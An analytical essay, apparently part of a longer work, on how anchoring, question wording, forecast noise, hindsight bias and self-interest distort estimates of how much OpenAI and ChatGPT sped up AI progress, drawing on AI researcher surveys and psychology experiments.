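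People tend to overestimate the chance that several conditions will all be met. For Google to have released a chatbot by the summer of 2023 without ChatGPT, its leaders would have had to approve the project, its engineers to finish on time, its lawyers to accept the risk, and so on. If there were seven such conditions, each with an independent 90 percent chance, the release was slightly less likely than not. The claim that Google would have done it may therefore be weaker than it sounds. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible events will happen, so the claim that some company would have released a chatbot may be stronger than it sounds. That claim is much weaker if the companies all hesitated for the same reason, because their chances were then not independent.

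### How wording moves AI researchers' dates

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047. They also asked about full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave that a 50 percent chance by 2116, 69 years later.

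It is hard to see how both dates could be right, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. Researchers also put full automation more than sixty years later than high-level machine intelligence in the 2022 survey and in the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for the automation of occupations than for tasks. They point out that only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after several others, in which respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it.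 A respondent who has just estimated that judges will not be automated until 2100 may anchor on that date. The earlier questions could also improve the estimate, if people who answer the question about tasks forget the difficult ones.

Another difference in wording leaves less room for such doubts. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the researchers for the probability that a milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They asked the other half for the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both formats describe the same belief, yet the 50 percent point for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away among researchers given fixed years and 17 years away among those given fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. When researchers instead estimated how far their own area had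 come towards human level during their careers, extrapolating from the median answer gave 19 years.

Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar inconsistency in 1974. They asked one group to choose a value for a quantity, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the odds were 9 to 1 that the true value lay on one side of it. They then showed the median answers to a second group and asked for the odds. The second group should also have said 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1. Neither group was well calibrated. Events that the first group considered 10 percent likely were true 24 percent of the time, while events that the second group considered 34 percent likely on average were true 26 percent of the time.

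This does not fully explain why asking about fixed years gives later dates for AI. If people keep their probability estimates too close to 50 percent, their forecasts will be more spread out, but the year in which they reach 50 percent should not change. Perhaps mentioning 50 years made a distant date seem more reasonable.

These surveys are now old, and researchers' views have changed, but the changes over time were smaller than the effects of wording. The 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a separate 2019 survey in which researchers also gave 2060. The widely reported fall to 2047 in 2023 was a change of 13 years, less than the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking.

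The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer AGI dates from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at forecasting, gave a median of 2047. The experts included economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so the 2050 median does not show that AI researchers have moved their earlier date of 2047.

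Panelists first estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median estimate was 80 percent. Their forecast dates assume that this happens. Without that assumption, the forecast would reach 50 percent only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), in about 2057. The condition in the question's wording therefore makes the 50 percent date about seven years earlier.

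Even professional forecasters can get such details wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same panel what share of its members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The average expert answered 23 percent, which the institute reported as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

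### The noise in a difference between two forecasts

A shared error, such as one from the wording of a question, cancels out in a subtraction. Random errors do so only if they are the same in both forecasts. Suppose a judge forecasts when AGI will arrive given that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then when it would have arrived otherwise. Each forecast has a random error with standard deviation s, which is roughly its typical size. The correlation between the errors is r, which is 1 if they are always identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

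variance of the difference = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

standard deviation of the difference = s × √(2(1 − r))

If s is five years, which is modest for a forecast of AGI, the noise in the estimated acceleration is as follows.

| Correlation between the errors | Noise in years | Noise in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 369 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 117 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.07 | 4 |

Even with a correlation of 0.99, the noise is more than twice the 16 weeks that Christiano's critic gave as an upper figure for ChatGPT. A 30-week difference between a judge's two forecasts is therefore almost no evidence about whether Christiano or the critic is right. Smaller errors reduce the noise, but not enough, since it is still about seven weeks when s is one year and r is 0.99.

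Averaging many judges' answers would reduce the noise. At a correlation of 0.99, about 340 judges with independent errors would reduce it from 37 weeks to two, and Grace and colleagues surveyed far more people than that. But each person would have to make both forecasts. If one group forecast AGI with ChatGPT and another group without it, the errors would be unrelated, and each group would need about 34,000 people. Averaging also wouldn't correct for an anchor, such as zero, that pulls everyone's estimated difference the same way.

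The forecasts also have to be made at the same time. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon, gave a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They had changed their minds largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If someone had asked Kokotajlo in August when such AI would arrive with Anthropic in existence, and in November when it would arrive without Anthropic, the difference between his answers might have suggested that Anthropic had delayed it by a year.

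Subtracting one forecast from another works better when the effect is large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast was 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The difference of 1.15 million is unlikely to be noise.

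The difference between forecasts of disease deaths under slow and fast AI progress might not be the effect of AI alone. If a war or a long recession slows AI progress, it will also cause more deaths from disease. Similarly, a forecaster who learns that nobody founded OpenAI might infer that few people believed in building very large models, in which case Google would have been slower too. To estimate OpenAI's effect, the forecaster has to imagine removing OpenAI while leaving everyone else's beliefs unchanged, which is not how people normally make a conditional forecast.

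### Estimating the difference directly

Experts can estimate an acceleration without forecasting AGI twice. Christiano and his critic asked how much ChatGPT had moved the date, whatever the date was, and so avoided the noise in such forecasts. Similarly, a doctor can estimate how many years smoking takes off a person's life without knowing when a particular smoker will die.

A doctor judging the effect of smoking can rely on studies of many smokers and non-smokers, but someone judging how much ChatGPT sped up AI progress needs a model of how other people would have behaved without it. They have to estimate how long a rival would have taken to release something as good, how much more investors spent in the meantime, and whether they would have spent it soon anyway. They also have to estimate how many researchers changed what they were working on and how much that helped.

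In a more realistic version of the Alder and Birch example, a judge knows only that Birch would have followed Alder after three to twelve months, and that the extra money and people made research 3 to 15 percent faster in the meantime. The acceleration is then between about three days and eight weeks. This twentyfold range is still much narrower than the noise from subtracting two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.99, so the direct method is clearly better for small effects.

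The range is only as reliable as the model behind it. A lasting boost to investment in computing power, for instance, could put the true figure far outside the range. Estimating directly, without a model, doesn't avoid the problem. A judge may say "about three weeks" only because it sounds modest but still interesting.

In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed academic scientists who use ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 250 of them imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and estimated how much sooner it would come with AI. About 72 percent expected AI to save at least three years, and 21.6 percent expected it to save seven to ten.

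The question included a baseline of ten years, so the scientists did not have to work one out. But that figure is also an anchor, and it limits the possible gain to ten years. If the baseline had been thirty years, many of them would presumably have named a larger gain, even though the benefits of AI would have been the same. They had also applied for expanded access to ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on it than most scientists. No one can supply a baseline for OpenAI's effect on AI, because that baseline is what people disagree about.

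### Ways to weaken an anchor

Paying people for accuracy does not reliably reduce anchoring. It did not do so in the wheel experiment, and the experts whom Becker and colleagues paid for accurate forecasts were still badly wrong, although anchoring may have had little to do with their errors.

Having judges write down their own estimates before they hear anyone else's seems to help more. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions several times. When the students could see each other's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. Anyone who wants new estimates of ChatGPT's effect should therefore collect them before showing people the old ones. This is difficult in a small field where many people have read the same LessWrong threads.

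People can reduce the influence of a number they have already seen by looking for reasons why it might be wrong. In a German experiment published in 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer mentioned either a high or a low price to car mechanics and dealers, then asked them to value a used car. The price had much less influence on those the researchers first asked to argue against it.

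A judge can also make a second estimate from a different starting point. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested a version of this in 2009 with questions about the dates of historical events. Participants gave a date, then supposed that it was wrong, thought about why, and gave another. The average of the two was closer to the truth than the first answer, though averaging the first answer with another person's helped more. To estimate when a similar chatbot would have appeared without ChatGPT, a judge might first work forward from November 2022, then start again from the state of Google's language models that summer and ask when Google's leaders would have felt ready to release one.

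Survey researchers can vary the starting point, as Grace and colleagues did when they gave different halves of their sample different wordings. They could ask half of a group of AI researchers whether ChatGPT brought AGI forward by more or less than a day, ask the other half whether it was more or less than five years, and then ask everyone for a best estimate. If one half said three days and the other said two years, that would show the respondents had little idea. If both halves said about a month, their estimates would deserve more trust than any offered so far. The experiment would be cheap, but nobody seems to have run it.

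## Hindsight and the sense that events were inevitable

A known outcome can also anchor people's judgments. Everyone who now judges how much OpenAI sped up AI knows that large language models worked and that ChatGPT succeeded. Hindsight bias may make both outcomes seem more certain than they did at the time.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave students in Israel about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read something false.

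| Outcome | Probability from students told no outcome | Probability from students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students also read about a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average, but few thought it had been certain.

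Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts they considered important. Those who thought the British had won gave an average rating of 5.8 out of 7 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. People who know about ChatGPT may similarly pick out the papers that led to it and forget the many that led nowhere.

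In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated it 9.2 percentage points more likely than uninformed students had. In a third, students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it. Judging what Google's managers believed about chatbots in 2021 is similar to the task in the third experiment.

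The second experiment is well known, but the evidence for its finding is mixed. For the war in Nepal, the average effect was only about one point, which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024.

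Hindsight bias is modest in the wider literature. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, about the same size. With an effect that large, roughly 65 percent of people who know the outcome give a higher probability than the average person who does not. Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the effect for real events like the release of ChatGPT is probably below average.

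Even a modest hindsight bias can shift an estimated date by months. Suppose that without OpenAI, some rival would have had a 40 percent chance each year of building a model like GPT-3. The average wait would have been 1 ÷ 0.4, or two and a half years. If hindsight raises a judge's estimate from 40 to 50 percent, the estimated wait falls to two years, and the judge underestimates OpenAI's effect by six months.

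### "I said it would", "it had to" and "I knew it would"

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three levels. People may misremember what they predicted, believe that the event had to happen, or believe that they personally could have foreseen it.

Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

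Of the three, the belief that an event had to happen matters most for the baseline. A researcher may correctly remember doubting in 2019 that larger language models would be much use, and still feel now that somebody was bound to build them. According to Roese and Vohs, this feeling grows when people can explain the outcome with a neat story. The story of modern AI is very neat, with the transformer in 2017 followed by more chips, more data and larger models.

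People may also remember an outcome as becoming likely earlier than it did. Florian Fessel, Kai Epstude and Neal Roese had people repeatedly estimate the probability of an outcome while a short sequence of events unfolded, then try to recreate those estimates once they knew the ending. Participants correctly remembered how their confidence had grown, but placed each increase too early. The sequences lasted less than a minute, so the size of the shift for events lasting years is unknown. But if Google's leaders became ready for a chatbot in early 2023 and a judge remembers them as ready in early 2022, the judge will underestimate OpenAI's effect by a year.

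Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues found no relation between the bias and expertise, as Roese and Vohs report. In one of the better studies, skilled baseball players misremembered their predictions about simulated hits less than novices did. But they got immediate feedback on dozens of swings, and nobody can get feedback on what would have happened without OpenAI.

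### Experts on the Cuban missile crisis

Hindsight can also mislead by making events seem inevitable. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied professional observers of world politics. Those who were committed to a general theory of politics and liked to settle on one explanation tended to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone differently.

Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The experts worked backwards from its peaceful end, estimating for each day how likely some peaceful ending had been. They also estimated how likely all the more violent endings had been, taken together. The two probabilities for any day should add up to 100 percent, and they came to only slightly more.

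The result changed when experts estimated the violent endings separately, divided into six kinds by features such as how far the fighting spread. The six probabilities added up to much more than the experts gave for violent endings as a whole, and adding the probability of peace brought the total to well over 100 percent. Experts who had gone through the alternatives in detail were more open to the idea that events could have gone differently, but they had also given too many of those alternatives too much probability.

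The wording of the question probably affects which facts people think of. Someone asked when peace became inevitable will think of the leaders' fear of nuclear war, while someone asked how war could have started will think of the American spy plane shot down over Cuba on 27 October. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both questions and weighing the conflicting intuitions.

To apply this to ChatGPT, suppose a judge gives an 80 percent chance that without OpenAI another company would have released an equally popular chatbot by the end of 2023. Asked separately, the same judge gives 20 percent to the first such product coming in 2024, 15 percent to 2025, and 10 percent to later. The total is 125 percent. Scaling the estimates to total 100 percent reduces the 80 percent to 64, but assumes each estimate is too high in the same proportion. The judge would do better to reconsider why 2024 seemed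 so plausible on its own.

Studying one company in depth can have the same effect as listing violent endings. A history of OpenAI includes many moments when GPT-3 might have been prevented. Microsoft might not have invested $1 billion in 2019, for example, or Amodei might have lost the argument for 10,000 chips. A reader who sees many such moments, but has not made a similar list of ways Google, Microsoft or Nvidia might have built a similar model, can easily conclude that the world needed OpenAI to get GPT-3. Roese and Vohs note that people tend to look for causes in individuals' intentions before considering market forces, which makes this mistake more likely.

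### What researchers wrote about scaling before GPT-3

Documents written before an outcome are a check on both errors, because the outcome could not have influenced them. Before OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, several researchers had argued in print that bigger models would keep getting better. A team at the Chinese company Baidu reported in December 2017 that errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fell predictably as the training data grew. The computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit more computing power had always worked best in the end. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published formulas for how much language models would improve at predicting text as they grew, though the formulas did not predict how useful the models would be.

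Others expected little from further scaling. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the field, wrote in January 2020 that GPT-2's failures, despite so much data and computing power, were a clear sign it was time to invest in different approaches. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in a paper written before GPT-3 that a system trained only on text could not learn what the text means. This disagreement is evidence against the claim some might make now that everybody knew scaling would work, and against the idea that only OpenAI believed in it.

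The models that companies built are better evidence of their beliefs. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Nvidia announced a model with 8.3 billion that August, Google followed with 11 billion in October, and Microsoft with 17 billion in February 2020. The record size had grown about elevenfold in a year. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in about February 2021, nine months after OpenAI did.

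Nine months is far less than the LessWrong commenter's three to seven years, but it is an answer to a narrower question. The trend starts with OpenAI's GPT-2, which probably encouraged the others to try larger models, so it cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed. The estimate also assumes that somebody would have paid for the next tenfold increase. Google's leaders refused to pool their computing power for a giant model even after they had seen GPT-3, which suggests nine months is too short.

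Doubts about scaling lasted well beyond GPT-3. In mid-2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 language-processing researchers whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17 percent agreed, although respondents had guessed that 47 percent would, so these researchers misjudged their colleagues' beliefs even without hindsight. The statement was strong, and people who rejected it could still have expected good chatbots. More importantly, how soon a rival would have acted depends on the most willing company with enough money, and the average researcher's opinion may be a poor guide to what that company would have done.

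### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

OpenAI presented ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview for learning from users' feedback. On the same day, Altman called it an early demo with many limitations. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* a year later that employees had bet before the launch on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

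The employees' bets are more informative than what staff said afterwards, because the employees made them before they knew the result, although journalists learned of the bets later. John Schulman, for example, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become so popular. His account fits the bets, but without them it would be hard to tell whether he was just being modest.

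If the demand for ChatGPT surprised even OpenAI's staff, managers elsewhere probably did not foresee it either. That weakens the argument that rivals would soon have released a chatbot because they could see how much money it would make. Some companies had also learned to be cautious. Two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew the public demo after three days of criticism.

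But a product can succeed without anyone expecting it to. Meta opened a chatbot to the American public in August 2022, and the start-up Character.AI opened one in September. Anthropic says it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Several companies could therefore have had a surprise hit. The bets show that OpenAI's employees thought a hit on this scale was unlikely, but they may have underestimated how much people wanted a good chatbot.

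These records fit the view that OpenAI changed the timing of AI more by making GPT-3 than by releasing ChatGPT, because several companies could have released a chatbot cheaply but few could have afforded to train GPT-3.

### When a high estimate is reasonable

Some events really were likely, and a high estimate of their probability in hindsight is correct. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, arguing that people should often raise their estimates after learning what happened, even when they are judging only what the evidence supported beforehand. People who were there usually had evidence that later judges lack, and evidence tends to point towards the truth. Later judges may also have misread the evidence they do have, and the outcome can help show in which direction they erred.

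Hedden's argument can be put into numbers. Suppose a judge is unsure what probability the evidence supported. If m is the average of the probabilities the judge considers possible, v is their variance, and evidence that supports a 70 percent chance is right 70 percent of the time, then:

justified estimate after learning that the event happened = m + v ÷ m

The more unsure a judge is about what the evidence showed at the time, the more learning the outcome should change their estimate of how likely it was. Suppose a judge thinks the evidence in 2019 supported either a 20 or an 80 percent chance that scaling would work, and finds both equally plausible. Their estimate starts at 50 percent and should rise to 68 percent when they learn that scaling worked. If the two possibilities are instead 40 and 60 percent, the estimate should rise only to 52 percent.

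By the same formula, Fischhoff's students may have been more sensible than they look. With four outcomes, their average starting probability was 25 percent. If they were unsure by about 16 points in either direction, an increase of 10.8 points was justified. Their extra confidence was misplaced because Fischhoff had assigned the outcomes at random, but they had no way of knowing that. Fischhoff acknowledged that people might be learning something from the outcome. A judge who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars, and then heard that they had won a fifth, should think a Gurkha victory more likely.

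Some evidence also points to real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier study in which people who learned the correct values for some objects misremembered their old estimates but also made better estimates for new objects. Hedden accepts that people can still raise their estimates too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

This defence gives only limited support to developers who say that someone else would have built the same thing. The success of language models is evidence that scaling was a good idea in 2019, and that a sensible rival might therefore have seen its promise. It is weaker evidence that any rival would have funded it, and where the record shows that Google's leaders refused, the record should count for more. Even if somebody was almost certain to build a ChatGPT-like product by 2030, it might not have come by 2023.

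### Warnings, alternatives and written predictions

Telling people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it. The LessWrong essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Of those who did not know whether a flood had followed, 24 percent thought precautions had been necessary. Of those who knew that it had, 57 percent found the city negligent, as did 56 percent of those who were also told to avoid hindsight bias. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

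Asking people to "consider the opposite" works better. This means explaining how something that did not happen could have happened. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, doctors who had been told a patient's diagnosis showed less hindsight bias if they first gave a reason for each possible diagnosis, not just the one they were told, though the bias did not disappear. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective. But in the analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce the bias, by whatever method, did not find smaller effects than the other studies.

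People asked for two ways events could have turned out differently usually show less hindsight bias, but people asked for ten may show more, because they struggle to think of so many and conclude that the actual outcome must have been likely. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for two or three. A short list also makes people less likely to give the alternatives too much probability, as Tetlock and Lebow's experts did. Someone judging ChatGPT's effect might explain how Google could have released a chatbot first, and how every large company could have held back until 2025, and then give one set of probabilities that adds up to 100 percent.

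How people are asked to look back can also help. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judging in hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 59 percent. When the same people then had to judge it from the standpoint of foresight, the average fell to 49 percent. Fischhoff's students were much worse at taking that standpoint, so it would be unwise to rely on instructions alone.

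A written prediction removes one part of the problem, since nobody has to remember what they thought. If it includes reasons, it may also reduce the sense that the outcome was inevitable. In 1987, Martin Davies reduced hindsight bias by helping people recover the thoughts they had before they learned the outcome. However, the value of a written record depends on its date and completeness. Someone who made many predictions can later publish only the ones that came true. Amodei's account of having written a document in 2017 about the power of sheer computing would be stronger evidence if he had published the document then.

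OpenAI's bets recorded what its staff expected of their own product. Staff could also have written down when they expected Google to release a chatbot if OpenAI did not, which would have been more useful for estimating how much the launch sped up AI. Nobody could have checked that prediction once OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but it would show what insiders believed before ChatGPT's success could influence them. AI companies could still record such predictions before their next major release and leave them with someone outside the company.

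## Self-interest in judgments of one's own responsibility

Writing down a prediction before a release keeps hindsight from biasing it, but self-interest still can, because the company already has a stake in the answer. Researchers have measured how a stake affects judgment by giving people the same facts but different interests. Their results are a good reason to be wary of AI developers' estimates of their own effect, but are less useful for determining whether those estimates are too low or too high.

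### Two sides of the same case file

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that the two ran with colleagues on a lawsuit over a road accident. A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000. Two participants, one playing each side, read the same 27 pages about the case. They then have 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and both pay legal fees for every five minutes they take. If they fail to agree, the driver pays what a judge who read the same pages has already awarded. Before negotiating, each participant guesses the judge's award and earns a reward for coming close.

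In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), pairs of business students played the motorcyclist and the driver in a lawsuit and guessed how much the judge had awarded. The actual award was $30,560. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed $21,783 more on average than those playing the driver, and about a third of these pairs failed to settle.

When people learn their roles seems to matter too. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a 1995 version in which some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and guessed the award. The pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle 28 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the others. People apparently give more weight to evidence for their own side as they read, and find it harder to shift an estimate in their own favor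 once they have made it.

A replication in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) makes this result less secure. Early knowledge of roles again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner regard the replication as successful, although their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

If the order does matter, AI companies have a problem, because many of their staff learn how close the competition is only after joining one of the competitors. Before recruits accept a job, a company could ask them how far behind its rivals are, then ask again a year later. Some of the change would come from what they had learned inside the company, but a large shift in the company's favour would be a reason to suspect bias.

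Arguing for a side can bias people's judgment even when they have no money at stake. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), law students argued a real insider-trading case in class, with sides assigned essentially at random, and then predicted anonymously who would win. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Someone who has spent years arguing in public that OpenAI started a race could be biased in the same way.

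People also choose comparisons that suit them. Babcock and Loewenstein report a study in which teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania named the districts they considered comparable with their own. The unions tended to name districts that paid more. Autor points out that, as real negotiators, the two sides may have been answering strategically. Developers who imagine AI without their company can similarly choose to think of Google's eager researchers or its reluctant managers.

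Some of the difference between insiders' and outsiders' estimates may come from who chooses to work at AI companies rather than from bias. Practising lawyers also predict wins for their own side, but Spamann notes that they partly choose which side to work for. AI researchers choose their employers too, and someone who thinks Anthropic greatly speeds up AI, and regrets it, is less likely to join the company and more likely to leave. Its staff would therefore give lower estimates than outsiders even if working there had never changed anyone's mind.

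Warnings do not help much. Spamann reminded some students to answer as neutral observers, which made no detectable difference. Babcock and colleagues had earlier found that people who learned about the bias expected their opponent to have it but thought they themselves were immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. It reduced the gap between the two sides' guesses to $4,676, and only 4 percent of pairs failed to settle. With 23 pairs, the remaining gap could be anything from zero to about $17,000, so the exercise may not remove the bias completely. But it takes little effort, and it closely resembles considering the opposite, which reduces hindsight bias.

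These experiments suggest that a developer's estimates, even when sincere, will favour whatever it is currently arguing for. A company accused of recklessness would probably underestimate its effect on AI progress, and one raising money would probably overestimate it.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The replacement excuse is the defence that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. It can be true, a convenient reason to do something harmful, or both.

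Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when the excuse is available. In Bonn, 124 people each chose between saving a healthy laboratory mouse and receiving €10 for its death, and 46.0 percent took the money. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one member took the money. In these groups 58.6 percent took it, and not one mouse survived. (The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have gassed, as participants learned afterwards.)

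The pattern was the same when people could either keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Falk and colleagues also had some groups choose one after another, so that each member knew whether somebody had already destroyed the group's donation. Selfish choices were even more common in these groups, and they also became more common when groups repeated the experiment after members had learned that the donation was lost. A developer who has watched rivals release one powerful model after another is in much the same position as somebody choosing late in the sequence.

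For nearly everyone in these groups the excuse was true. In the charity experiment 41.7 percent of members chose to donate, so the chance that a person's seven companions would all donate was:

chance of being decisive = 0.417⁷ ≈ 0.2 percent

Participants greatly overestimated this chance. Uninvolved people, whom Falk and colleagues paid for accuracy, gave similar estimates, so the participants do not seem to have talked themselves into the excuse and, if anything, relied on it too little.

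But the excuse was true only of individuals. Any group would have saved its €120 donation if all eight members had refused the money, and each person who took it made the excuse true for the other seven. The same may be true of AI companies. Each may be right that the others would have gone ahead, while all of them together determine how fast AI develops.

Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the Enron chief financial officer who went to prison for his part in the company's fraud, as saying that if he had refused, Enron would just have found someone else, "but that doesn't excuse it". Fastow distinguished what would have happened without him from whether that excused him. Only the first determines the size of a counterfactual acceleration. If a rival really would have released the same product a week later, the acceleration is a week, even if the developer mentions the rival for self-serving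 reasons.

Replacement in AI is also a matter of degree, because the substitute may come late. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a rival would have done the same work three months later, and a 10 percent chance that it would have taken three years. The expected acceleration is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 36, or 6.3 months. A developer who says that somebody else would soon have done it is probably right, but more than half of the expected acceleration comes from the 10 percent chance that this is wrong.

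Economists disagree about how far social norms restrain people from using the excuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, concluded from a series of experiments that a clear norm of moral conduct can limit the excuse's influence. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found much less restraint. In their experiment, five buyers and five sellers traded for profit, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only once, 16 percent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that nobody could prevent a trade by staying out, 83 percent did. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in both markets, so they were breaking a norm they held.

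| Harmful choice | Share choosing it when hard to replace | Share choosing it when easy to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Taking €10 for the death of mice | 46% | 59% |
| Keeping €10 instead of donating, everyone choosing at once | 40% | 58% |
| Keeping €10 instead of donating, choosing in turn | 40% | 72% |
| Trading for a tiny profit at the expense of vaccines | 16% | 83% |

AI developers have even less to restrain them than these traders did, because their field has no clear norm against speeding AI up. Many of their colleagues and customers think faster progress is better.

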